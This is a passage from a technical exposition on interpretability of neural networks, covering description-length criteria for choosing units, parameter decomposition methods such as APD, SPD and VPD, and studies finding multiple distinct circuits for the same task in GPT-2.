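| A and B agree on 80% of inputs | 2.00 bits | 1.91 bits |

Description length favours splitting only when the features are strongly correlated. It can favour a hierarchy where sparsity does not. Suppose a fifth of texts mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. Encoding separate units for "bird" and "other animal" takes 0.94 bits per text. Encoding whether there is an animal and, if so, whether it is a bird takes 0.92 bits, although this is less sparse because more units are active on average.

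*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to units with several dimensions. Its autoencoders group directions into blocks, and each block is active or inactive as a whole. The description has four parts: which blocks are active, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary.

Blocks shorten the description mostly by reducing the bits needed to name what is active. Naming 8 active directions out of 4,096 takes about 80.7 bits. If the directions come in blocks of four, naming 2 active blocks out of 1,024 takes 19.0 bits. Larger blocks also leave less error, but they require more coordinates. On activations from DINOv3, an image model, blocks of two to four dimensions were the best compromise and gave a shorter description than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested. When blocks could have up to 16 dimensions,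 they effectively used about three on average.

On artificial data made by adding points from known curves and surfaces, blocks recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each original contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. So blocks can recover the true units when the data consist of such sums. But rotating the directions inside a block together with their coordinates leaves the block's contribution unchanged, so those directions are arbitrary and this kind of code can identify a subspace at best.

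### The shortest description depends on the code

In the table for A and B, the preference for two or three units comes entirely from encoding each unit separately. Whether A and B are present determines which of the three split units is active, and vice versa. A code that describes all the units jointly therefore needs the same number of bits for both dictionaries. In the correlated case it needs 1.72 bits, which is lower than either figure in the table.

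The same objection applies to the three layers that write the French feature. If their units always activate together, a joint code can specify the first in 10 bits, and the other two follow from it. Which units belong together has to be stated only once, not for every input. The layer-local description is then slightly shorter per input than the 11.6 bits for the cross-layer unit. The cross-layer description seemed shorter only because the earlier code specified each layer's unit independently.

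Ayonrinde and colleagues encode features separately because a large dictionary has far too many combinations of features for people to consider. They argue that people can understand an explanation only if they can understand each feature by itself and then add up the results, a property they call independent additivity. This is a reasonable requirement for an explanation, but it concerns what suits human readers. A network could use strongly dependent units, and this criterion would still penalize the description that listed them.

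The usual reply to worries about the choice of code is the invariance theorem from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, which studies the shortest program that produces some data. If $K_1(x)$ and $K_2(x)$ are the lengths of the shortest programs for $x$ in two universal programming languages, then

$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le c$$

for every $x$. The constant $c$ depends on the two languages but not on $x$. The proof is short: a program in one language can run in the other if we put an interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter has a fixed length.

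This is too weak to settle which units to choose. If two explanations differ in length by less than $2c$, switching languages can reverse their order, and an interpreter may take thousands of bits. At $n=3$, the table and the steps differ by only one unit, or 100 bits at the earlier rate. Even a small change to the language can matter: if XOR is a single operation, the steps need only $n+1$ units and are already shorter than the table at $n=2$, with three units instead of four.

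The theorem also applies only to languages that can express any program, which the codes in these papers cannot do. The code that names the XOR units one by one cannot express "exactly one of each pair", so its disadvantage grows without bound, by 38 bits with every true input. Researchers cannot avoid the problem by using the true shortest program, because no algorithm can find it for arbitrary data.

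Methods that divide up weights face the same choice. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, divide a network into parameter components, which are vectors in weight space that sum to the network's weights. They assign each input the length

$$\sum_{c\ \text{in use}} \Big(\log_2 C + \alpha \sum_\ell \text{rank}(P_{c,\ell})\Big),$$

where $C$ is the number of components and $P_{c,\ell}$ is the part of component $c$ in weight matrix $\ell$. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it reads. Two rank-one components that are always used together cost $2\log_2 C + 2\alpha$ separately but $\log_2 C + 2\alpha$ when merged, because they need only one name.

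Braun and colleagues introduce $\alpha$ as a number of bits of precision but then treat it as a setting that controls how finely the network is decomposed. At $\alpha=0$, the whole network is a single component. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, every component shrinks to rank one. The principle gives the best decomposition for a given $\alpha$, but the researcher has to choose $\alpha$.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a similar cost to group small components, and derive a rule for when to merge two of them. Suppose two rank-one components are used equally often, and a fraction $q$ of the uses of either one coincides with a use of the other. With $k$ components in total, merging shortens the description if

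$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

For 3,072 components, this means merging components whose overlap exceeds about 15% if $\alpha=1$, 63% if $\alpha=10$ and 90% if $\alpha=50$. Components that always occur together merge at any finite $\alpha$. But two layers that cooperate on only 70% of the relevant texts could count as one unit or two, depending on $\alpha$.

The two terms in the description length correspond to different readers. Someone who has the full list of components and wants to compare many inputs needs only the components' names. Someone who wants to understand a single input without that list needs the matrices themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues set $\alpha$ according to how much they care about each, and say they did not tune it carefully.

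### Data and tolerated error

Even with a fixed code, the best units depend on the inputs in the dataset. If only 20 of the 1,024 true combinations for $n=10$ occur, a table needs 20 units, while the steps still need 21. The table also has a lower L0, but it fails on any new combination. An explanation chosen on narrow data can therefore describe memorization even when the network uses a general procedure. A table is also practical for a task with few cases. Shi and colleagues cite a transcoder that had a separate lookup-table feature for each sum.

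The tolerated error also matters. An exact description must include every small fluctuation in the activations, while a very loose one can leave out rare features. Fel and colleagues set the limit by making DINOv3's activations coarser and measuring when performance dropped. A description that explained about 80% of the variance was good enough for image classification and segmentation, but depth estimation required about 90% to keep 95% of its accuracy. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at both limits, so this conclusion does not depend on which task sets the limit.

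The tolerated error also affects how precisely we must state the units. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that rounding errors in a component add up over all the inputs that use it, so a frequently used component needs more precision. If the damage from rounding grows with the square of the rounding error, a component used four times as often needs one extra bit for each of its numbers. They also suggest making the cut-off for counting a component as used adjustable instead of fixed. A single decomposition could then give either a short description containing only the main components or a longer, more accurate one.

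### Activations, weights or the computation itself

The results a code has to reproduce can matter more than how it encodes them. Suppose the inputs in the ten-XOR example are random, and the description only has to give the final answer. The answer is true for only one input in 1,024, so the table nearly always has no active units. The stepwise network has about five active XOR units on a typical input, and a description that includes them uses extra bits for intermediate results it doesn't have to give.

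Suppose the description must also reproduce the intermediate results. In each pair, at most one of the two units is active. A table needs an entry for every combination except the one with nothing active, which makes $3^{10}-1 = 59{,}048$ entries, compared with 21 stepwise units. An efficient code takes 15 bits per random input for both, so the stepwise description is shorter overall because its units take less space to state.

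Adding intermediate results still does not distinguish the parallel and chain wirings of the French case. Their activations are identical, so any description of the activations has the same length for both.

Descriptions of weights can have this problem too. In both wirings, each of the three neurons has one reading vector and one writing vector, in separate weight matrices, so the total rank is six. A single component containing all three neurons therefore has a description length of $\log_2 C + 6\alpha$ in either network, even though one operation would summarize the parallel wiring and the chain needs its steps in order.

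Bushnaq and colleagues argue that dictionary methods shorten the description of a network's activations, and their own method shortens the description of the weights the network uses on each input, but researchers want to understand the computation, meaning the sequence of nonlinear operations that turns the input into the output. They call the length of the weight description "merely a proxy measure" for the length of a description of the computation.

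They give an example where the proxy fails. A single rank-one matrix may serve two unrelated circuits that are rarely needed at the same time. Splitting it into two components would make each easier to understand, but at least one of them would be in use whenever the original is. Counting the components in use therefore gives no reason to split it. Their method adds a further penalty that is larger for one component used half the time than for two that are each used a quarter of the time. They justify this partly by the extra precision that frequently used components need, but they chose the formula largely because it worked in experiments.

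The penalty addresses only this failure, and they suspect there are others. They know of no principled, general measure of how simple a component's computation is. Without one, a short list of weights is useful evidence of a simple mechanism but cannot show that the mechanism is the simplest available.

### Ties between layers

Suppose researchers agree on the code, the data, the tolerated error and what to describe. Two descriptions can still have exactly the same length.

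If the aim is to describe only a network's outputs, the AND neuron that can sit in layer 1 or layer 3 without changing them has an equally long description in either layer. Its reading and writing vectors are the same in both positions, and a fixed-length label for the layer takes the same number of bits. The description length used by Braun and colleagues is also the same, $\log_2 C + 2\alpha$, because it adds up ranks regardless of layer.

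We could break the tie by giving earlier layers shorter labels, which would favour layer 1. Reversing the labels would be equally justified and would favour layer 3. Unless we have an independent reason to expect computation in early layers, the result reflects only our choice of labels.

A neuron split between the two layers also gives the same output, but it has a reading vector and a writing vector in each layer, so its description length is $\log_2 C + 4\alpha$ even as a single component. Choosing the shortest description therefore rules out the continuous range of splits, which weight decay could not do, and leaves the two unsplit placements.

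The tie disappears if the description has to reproduce the network's actual weights. A neuron in layer 1 then has to appear in layer 1, and if training has split it between two layers, the description must include both halves. Whether the halves form one unit or two still depends on the code. Braun and colleagues' measure favours one unit because a second name adds to the total, but that name would add nothing under a code in which the second half can be inferred from the first.

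## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

Nothing in a transcoder's usual training ties its features to the weights of the model it imitates, so it can reach the right outputs by steps the model never takes. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, written as one long vector $\theta$, and splits them into parameter components:

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C.$$

Each component has an entry for every weight in the network, though most entries may be zero. A component can therefore be part of one neuron or span several layers.

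A vector can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways, so the methods add conditions. The network should need only a few components on any input, and each component should be simple. Removing any combination of the unneeded components should leave the output unchanged. Braun and colleagues illustrate this with a network that uses neurons in several layers to store the fact that the sky is blue. They expect a single direction in weight space to hold the fact. Changing the weights along that direction should affect the output only on texts that use the fact.

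Requiring components to add up to the real weights already rules out some mistakes that transcoders make. In the chain wiring of the French case, the second neuron reads $v$. A transcoder can read $u$ instead, but parameter components must add up to a reading vector along $v$.

The same requirement preserves the intermediate step in the network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which a CLT reduced to a single step. The network's last neuron has a threshold of 1, and its inputs total 2 when the answer is true and at most 1 when it is false. Multiplying the neuron's input weights by some $m$ between 0 and 1 makes its output $\text{ReLU}(2m-1)$ on true inputs, which is too small unless $m=1$. On false inputs, the output is still 0 for every $m$. These weights are therefore necessary on exactly the true inputs, so a valid decomposition must include them.

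### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025. It trains the components with three losses:

- A faithfulness loss penalizes the difference between the sum of the components and the network's weights.
- A minimality loss uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on an input. It then adds up only the $k$ components with the largest estimates, runs the network with those weights and penalizes any change in the output.
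- A simplicity loss penalizes the ranks of the active components, added up over all layers. Ranks are hard to optimize directly, so APD uses a smooth substitute based on singular values.

In some experiments they also trained the hidden activations to match, because the selected components might otherwise produce the right output by a different computation.

In the 2022 toy model of superposition, which represents five features in two dimensions, APD found one component per feature. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about a tenth too short. Singular value decomposition could not have found all five, because it can split a matrix of rank 2 into at most two pieces.

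APD is hard to use on larger networks. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the results depend heavily on $k$, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. Gradient-based estimates of a component's importance can also be wrong. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 1 from one component and $-2$ from another. Its output and gradient are both 0, so both components appear unimportant, but removing the second raises the output to 1.

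### Subcomponents and random masks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems with a method known as SPD. It splits each weight matrix $W^l$ separately into rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

$$W^l \approx \sum_c U^l_c \,(V^l_c)^\top.$$

A subcomponent reads the activations along $V$ and writes along $U$. It takes only two vectors to store, and a matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, which allows for superposition.

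SPD replaces the gradient estimates with a causal importance $g$ for each subcomponent on each input. When $g$ is 0, we can remove any fraction of the subcomponent without affecting the output, and when $g$ is 1, we cannot remove any of it. Measuring $g$ directly would require testing every combination of removals, so SPD trains small neural networks to predict it.

During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

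$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $g=1$, the mask is always 1. If $g=0$, it can take any value from 0 to 1, and if $g=0.6$, it lies between 0.6 and 1. One loss penalizes any change in the network's output under these masks, and another penalizes high importances. The predictors therefore learn to assign a high importance only where removal would do damage.

Using $g$ itself as the mask would be simpler, but it would remove all the unneeded subcomponents at once, so it could treat subcomponents that cancel each other as unneeded. Suppose two subcomponents add 1 and $-1$ to the same output. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Random masks vary the two independently, so both count as important.

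The parameter symmetries described earlier cause few problems for this kind of method. If a change of basis turns $W_Q$ into $M^{-\top}W_Q$, we can replace the writing vector $U$ of each query subcomponent with $M^{-\top}U$ and adjust the key subcomponents to match. The new subcomponents sum to the new weights, and the network gives the same outputs as before under every mask. The best decompositions of two networks related by such a symmetry therefore correspond one to one, provided the importance predictors can adapt to the new coordinates.

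### A lookup table made of weights

Random masks also exclude a decomposition that satisfies the other conditions but has nothing to do with how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues construct it by creating a separate component for each input in the dataset. Each component reproduces the network's output on its own input and has an importance of 0 on all others. One more component, with an importance of 0 on every input, contains the remainder, so the components sum to the network's weights even though each input needs only one of them.

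For a network with a single weight, $y=2x$, and a dataset of 100 inputs, the lookup table has 100 components equal to 2 and a remainder of $-198$, which add up to 2. If we use the importances as masks, one component is active at a time and every output is correct. If we choose $r$ at random for the other 100 components, the total weight misses 2 by about 50 on average. The decomposition with a single component equal to 2 passes the test, because that component is needed on every nonzero input.

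Free ablation also lets researchers combine explanations of different inputs. If one set of components explains the network on one input and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should give the right output on both. In the lookup table, however, combining the components for two inputs gives a weight of 4 and doubles both outputs.

The same reasoning explains why SPD should not split features as transcoders do. In one test, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey inserted a two-by-two identity matrix into the middle of the toy model of superposition. A transcoder could describe this step with more and more finely tuned features. SPD found only two subcomponents out of the 20 available, the minimum for a matrix of rank 2.

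But the choice of those two subcomponents is partly arbitrary. If $p$ and $q$ are any two unit vectors at right angles in the plane, then

$$I = pp^\top + qq^\top.$$

When a network needs both pieces on nearly every input, masks give little or no reason to prefer one pair to another, so the evidence identifies only the sum of the two pieces.

### From random to adversarial masks

Random masks test the average case and can miss rare combinations that do serious damage. Suppose 100 subcomponents judged unneeded each contribute to one output, half of them adding $0.1$ and half adding $-0.1$. With random masks, the output typically changes by about 0.3. Removing only the 50 negative contributions raises it by 5, but random sampling would almost never produce that combination.

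In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added an adversary in adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). The adversary adjusts $r$ by gradient ascent to change the network's output as much as possible, and the decomposition is trained to resist these changes. VPD also keeps the random masks, mainly to keep training from stalling early on. It replaces SPD's small predictors with one transformer that takes the activations at every layer and position as input, because a subcomponent's importance can depend on what later layers do.

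An unrestricted adversary would make the test too strict. When circuits share neurons in superposition, the inactive ones contribute small amounts of noise that normally cancel out. An adversary could remove only the negative noise, as in the example of 100 subcomponents, and make every inactive circuit look important. In the tests after training, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same values of $r$ for all texts in a batch. During training, the values carry over from one batch to the next. Both restrictions make it harder to exploit the noise on one particular text, and favour attacks that reveal a systematic fault.

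### Functions spread over several MLPs

To find out whether parameter decomposition can recover cross-layer units, Braun and colleagues trained a toy network to compute

$$y_i = x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$$

for 100 inputs, only a few of which are nonzero at once. The residual stream already carries each $x_i$ to the output, so the MLPs have to supply the 100 ReLU functions. They have only 50 neurons in total, 25 in each of two MLPs.

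APD learned components that each compute the function for one input, using neurons in both MLPs. It needed no separate grouping step because an APD component can cover several layers. The results were less clean than for a network with all 50 neurons in one MLP, and more components handled two functions instead of one. APD also worked poorly on networks with more than two layers because it was very sensitive to its settings.

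SPD succeeded on the two-layer network and on a harder one with 102 inputs and 51 neurons spread over three MLPs. In each MLP's input matrix, it found one subcomponent for each function, which closely matched the weights the network used for that function, although the results varied with the random seed. However, SPD did not itself group subcomponents from different MLPs into cross-layer units. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey could easily see which ones belonged together because they knew which functions the network had learned.

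The two methods decomposed the output matrices differently. On the one-layer network, APD divided the output matrix into about 100 components, roughly one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were nearly always needed together and so formed one component of rank 50. In the deeper networks, the corresponding component spanned every layer. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's result to a badly chosen $k$.

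SPD can fail in a similar way. When the penalty on importances was too high, it also split the output matrix into about one piece per function. But the importances then fell well below 1 and the network's outputs became less accurate, so the setting could be recognised as wrong from the reconstruction error. This is some evidence that one decomposition fits the network better than the other.

These tests do not show whether the layers work jointly or in sequence. The network reads $x_i$ from the same residual stream direction that it must write $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ to, so the second MLP reads the original input plus whatever the first MLP has added. This arrangement is closer to the mixed wiring of the French case than to the purely parallel one, but both methods describe each function as one unit.

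### The dispute over the toy task

The network appears to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" because they were unsure whether it was computation in superposition, in which a network computes more functions than it has neurons by sharing neurons between functions. They suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition normally does.

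*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) supports their doubts. The network stores its inputs along random directions that overlap slightly, so the value it reads back for one input contains small amounts of the others. This has the same effect as adding an unintended mixture of the inputs to the training targets. The network's advantage over one that computes only 50 of the functions grew with the size of this mixture and disappeared without it. The neurons' directions also concentrated in the subspace where the mixture was strongest. A simple solution built only from the mixture reproduced the general pattern of errors but did not match the trained network's performance.

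In a 2026 follow-up, researchers removed the residual connection, which also removed the mixture. When they trained the one-layer network on the usual squared error, it computed half the functions well and did not compute the rest. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each function used between five and seven of the 50 neurons, and different functions used overlapping sets. This network does seem to compute in superposition, so it is a better test for parameter decomposition. However, it cannot be used to test cross-layer units because it has only one hidden layer.

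In the earlier tests on deeper toy networks, APD and SPD found the weights for each function, which were spread over several MLPs. Given the dispute, though, these tests are weak evidence that either method can separate functions that share neurons in superposition, and a language model may contain many such functions.

### A language model with 67 million parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. On average the model needed 205 of them at each token position.

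The original model had a cross-entropy loss of 2.71 on held-out text. The loss rose to 2.84 with random masks and to 2.94 when only the subcomponents with nonzero importance remained. The increase to 2.94 is substantial, because the original model had reached that loss after about 12% of its training compute.

They also compared VPD with PLTs and CLTs by replacing all four MLPs at once. With each method's usual training, VPD increased the loss less for a given number of active units, under all three ways they counted units. This setup gives VPD an advantage because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on each MLP's output.

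When the transcoders were also trained on the final output, VPD lost its overall advantage, but the transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. Some PLTs were trained with every layer receiving the original model's activations. The best of these increased the loss by only 0.18 under those conditions, but the PLTs trained this way increased it by 2.9 to 3.5 when each layer received activations that already contained the errors of earlier replacements. VPD's increase stayed between about 0.32 and 0.42 under all the conditions tested.

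Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for particular errors and did not simply copy each MLP. We would expect a faithful decomposition to be stable, as VPD is, but VPD's training also includes many partial removals across layers, which are similar to the conditions in the test.

VPD avoided feature splitting more clearly. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (they counted use differently here). The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

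In a small PLT, 57% of the features had several close matches in a larger PLT, but only 2.7% of the subcomponents in a small VPD decomposition had several in a larger one. The 2.7% figure is weaker evidence than the constant count, because VPD subcomponents from different runs often have no close match at all.

### Units that span attention heads

Transcoders usually replace only the MLPs, while VPD also decomposes the attention matrices. A query subcomponent reads one direction in the residual stream and can write to the queries of every head in its layer. Most query and key subcomponents in the second layer had nonzero weights in all six heads. That alone does not show that the heads share a computation, so Bushnaq and colleagues examined how the model attends to recent tokens.

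One head in this layer puts most of its attention on the previous token, and several others put a substantial share there. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent seem to produce this behaviour across the heads. Each was needed at more than 96% of token positions. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query subcomponents had little effect. Deleting the pair's contribution to the attention scores eliminated the behaviour in every head that showed it strongly or moderately.

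This is good evidence for a unit that spans heads, although VPD's penalty also favours such units because it counts a subcomponent that writes to six heads only once, rather than once per head. The CLT penalty similarly favours features that write to many layers, but VPD's subcomponents still have to add up to the real weights and preserve the model's output under masking.

The choice of masks matters when tracing a circuit, as an example with brackets shows. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the important attention outputs of the second layer from the original model lowers this to 0.015. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the same outputs from a version of the model that kept only the subcomponents in their circuit diagram. The probability stayed near 1 with the importances as masks, but fell to 0.021 with adversarial masks,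 close to the result in the original model.

A search that used the importances as masks found a circuit of 14 subcomponents that predicted the bracket correctly, but that circuit failed completely under adversarial masks. A search with adversarial masks kept 162 subcomponents for a similar prediction earlier in the same text. The smaller circuit therefore omits much of what the model uses.

In the bracket circuit, the second layer also seems to bring information about the opening bracket to the current token, and this information seems to help trigger a third-layer query that looks for an opening bracket. The evidence comes from gradients, which can give inaccurate estimates of the size of such effects. Cutting only the connection between the second layer's output and this query would be a more direct test.

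### Agreement between runs and resistance to attack

If a method identifies a model's units, separate training runs should find the same ones. On the toy models of superposition, SPD matched the true weights with an average cosine similarity of 1.000. On the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues matched each unit in one run to the most similar unit in another, averaged the cosine similarities, and found much less agreement.

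| Units compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| PLT features, trained on MLP outputs | 0.81 |
| CLT features, trained on MLP outputs | 0.61 |
| PLT features, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| CLT features, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD writing directions | 0.48 |
| VPD whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD subcomponents after grouping | 0.32 |

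The figure of 0.28 understates the agreement. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their reading and writing directions, so two moderate values give a low product. Before training, the similarity was only 0.01. Transcoders trained in the usual way still agree much better.

Grouping the subcomponents raised agreement between runs only from 0.28 to 0.32. Arbitrary splits like that of the identity matrix could explain part of the disagreement, because two runs might divide the same group of weights differently. But then grouping should have raised agreement sharply, since the sum of a group does not depend on how we divide it. Either the runs also form different groups, or they differ in more than how they split each group.

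Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be a space of equally good and faithful decompositions instead of one correct decomposition. The results could also mean that training fails to find the best one.

The decomposition also falls short of its own definition of an unneeded part. Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversary search for harmful combinations among the subcomponents that VPD had marked as unneeded, and measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions:

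| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, guessing uniformly among all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would give a divergence of at most about 10.8. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts therefore severely damages the model's predictions. Because the adversary had to use the same masks on all 128 texts in the batch, the explanation that it is exploiting harmless noise is less convincing, though still possible.

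Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how resistant a decomposition should be to removals. They suggest requiring only that it survive the removals researchers are likely to make in practice. This standard is sensible for editing a model, but it makes the set of acceptable decompositions depend on what researchers want to do with them.

### Grouping subcomponents across layers

Each VPD subcomponent lies in one weight matrix, so cross-layer units appear only if researchers group the subcomponents afterwards. Bushnaq and colleagues start with each subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merge pairs of groups, usually in ways that shorten the description of which groups the model needs on each input. A group counts as needed whenever any of its members is. They keep the grouping reached when further merging no longer shortens the description. The setting $\alpha$ fixes how much overlap a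 merge requires, so it determines the number and size of the cross-layer units.

In the bracket example, this procedure combined one subcomponent from the second layer's value matrix with two from the third layer's to form a cross-layer unit. The model needs all three mainly on opening angle brackets. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely grouped subcomponents, however, because most were easy to interpret separately.

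The procedure also misses links between token positions, because it counts two subcomponents as used together only if both are needed at the same token. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Its query acts at the current token and its key at an earlier one. The two may never be needed at the same position, so the procedure would not group them, however closely their functions are linked.

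Grouping after training can also make the masks too strict. Suppose subcomponents in two layers belong to one unit, and their contributions cancel on some inputs. Removing the whole unit is harmless on those inputs, but VPD masks its parts independently and marks both as needed. Learning the groups during training would avoid this problem, though Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether it is serious in practice. In their 2025 paper, they acknowledged that both APD and SPD favour mechanisms within single layers, and also suggested subcomponents that have rank one but extend over every matrix in the network.

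In the French case, the network needs all three neurons on exactly the same texts under either wiring, so the procedure would merge them into one unit in both networks. A diagram that draws the unit as a single node would look the same for both networks, even though the unit's reading weights differ.

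## Different subnetworks that perform the same task in language models

Many circuit studies of pretrained language models use whole attention heads and MLP layers as units, which are coarser than features or parameter components. A circuit is then a set of edges between these units. Every unit's output stays in the residual stream, so an edge can run from it to the input of any later unit. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges if we count each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

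A search algorithm looks for a small set of edges that can perform a task with the other edges switched off. Researchers often present the result as "the" circuit for the task, even though Méloux and colleagues found many different circuits for the same task in toy networks. Two studies from 2026 also found this in pretrained models, but give different interpretations of it.

### Searching for a second subnetwork

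A standard test is indirect object identification. After "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to", the model should predict "Jason". A subnetwork passes if it gives "Jason" a higher probability than "Dustin", so random guessing is correct half the time.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used a search that learns a number $l_e$ for every edge $e$. The higher the number, the more likely the search is to keep the edge. Training rewards three things: correct answers from the kept edges alone, a small number of kept edges, and poor performance from the edges left out. After finding one subnetwork $R$, they searched again with an added penalty on reusing its edges:

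$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \text{sigmoid}(l_e).$$

Here $|E|$ is the total number of edges, and the sigmoid function turns $l_e$ into a number between 0 and 1. The search found two subnetworks of GPT-2 small that both perform the task perfectly.

| | Subnetwork A | Subnetwork B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the subnetwork alone | 100% | 100% |
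| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two subnetworks share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. Without the penalty, the subnetworks found from two different random seeds overlapped by 18.5%, so repeating the search would not have shown how different two good subnetworks can be. On eight other test sets, covering grammar and code completion, the penalized pairs overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every subnetwork was at least 91% accurate.

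The two subnetworks for the names task use many of the same heads and MLP layers, with an overlap of 64.2%, but connect them differently. In the pair with the lowest overlap, the two subnetworks have quite different numbers of edges into the middle MLP layers, and most of the edges they share are in early layers. On a set of grammar tests, one subnetwork concentrated its attention edges around layers 6 and 7, while another spread them more evenly and used later layers more. The model's weights never changed, so both subnetworks are partial descriptions of the same network, even though their differences resemble a computation moving between layers.

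### What twenty subnetworks have in common

Chen and colleagues repeated the penalized search until they had 20 subnetworks for the names task, with an average of 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. They conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core.

However, the searches kept returning to the same parts of the model, despite a penalty for doing so. Twenty random sets of this size would cover about 14,300 edges and almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, whereas the twenty sets found share 11. Those 11 edges alone are over 90% accurate.

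Three of those 11 edges are enough for 86.7% accuracy. They form a single path from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, then to the values of one attention head in layer 10, and then to the output. Removing these three edges from the 20 subnetworks lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%, which is close to guessing. The subnetworks therefore all depend on this path, so they are not 20 independent ways of performing the task.

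In the full model, removing any one of the path's three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single edge is indispensable. But removing one edge already breaks the path, so the path alone can't explain why removing a second does so much more damage. The edges must also interact with other parts of the model.

When Chen and colleagues banned all three edges from the search, they found no subnetwork with more than 80% accuracy. They then separated the prompts by the order of the names and found accurate subnetworks without those edges for each group. This separation makes the task easier because the answer is always the first name mentioned in one group and always the second in the other. A subnetwork can then answer by position and ignore which name is repeated, so these results do not show that the model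 has another way of performing the original task.

### Zero ablation and a choice between two names

Chen and colleagues switched off edges by setting their contributions to zero, which can produce a solution that the intact model doesn't use. In the three-edge path, the attention head's queries and keys receive no input and contain only their fixed biases, so every token gets the same attention score and the head averages over the prompt. The wrong name appears twice in that average and the right name once. If the head lowers the probability of the names it attends to, it will lower the wrong name's probability more. This would explain how such a small path can pass, but in the intact model the head can give different tokens different amounts of attention.

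The scoring also makes the task easier, because a subnetwork only has to rank one name above another, even if it gives both a tiny probability. Far fewer subnetworks would pass if they had to reproduce all the model's next-token probabilities.

Chen and colleagues' checks with two other search methods help show how much each choice matters. ACDC removes edges one at a time if doing so has little effect, and they varied only the order in which it examined the heads within a layer. Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep and replaces the activations on removed edges with substitutes instead of setting them to zero. For this method, they varied the random seed.

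| Search on the names task | Edges in every run | Edges in at least one run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, activations from an altered prompt | 174 | 608 | 29% |
| ACDC, zeros | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |
| Edge Pruning, match all next-token probabilities | 226 | 787 | 29% |
| Edge Pruning, match only the task answer | 35 | 644 | 5% |

Zero ablation and narrow scoring are each associated with much lower agreement between circuits. Neither explains all of the disagreement, because even the stricter searches return noticeably different circuits.

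### An argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that we should expect subnetworks with little overlap. They ignore normalization and assume that each edge adds a fixed vector to the model's output scores on each prompt. Choosing a subnetwork then means choosing which set of vectors to add, and two different sets can have nearly the same sum.

Suppose the model has $E$ edges and each subnetwork keeps $s$ of them. There are $\binom{E}{s}$ possible subnetworks. Let $D$ be the number of output scores across all prompts, and let $B$ be the most that one edge can change any score. If we round every score to the nearest multiple of $\delta$, the number of distinct results is at most

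$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^D.$$

If $\binom{E}{s} > K$, at least two subnetworks have scores that round to the same result, so their scores differ by at most $\delta$. A stricter version of this counting argument guarantees such a pair with little overlap. If the full model's top-scoring answer leads by a wide enough margin, it still ranks first after small changes in the scores.

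However, the count shows only that the two subnetworks agree with each other. The proof assumes separately that they agree with the full model. It also assumes that contributions are fixed, which is reasonable for small changes to a model but doubtful here, because these subnetworks remove more than 95% of the edges.

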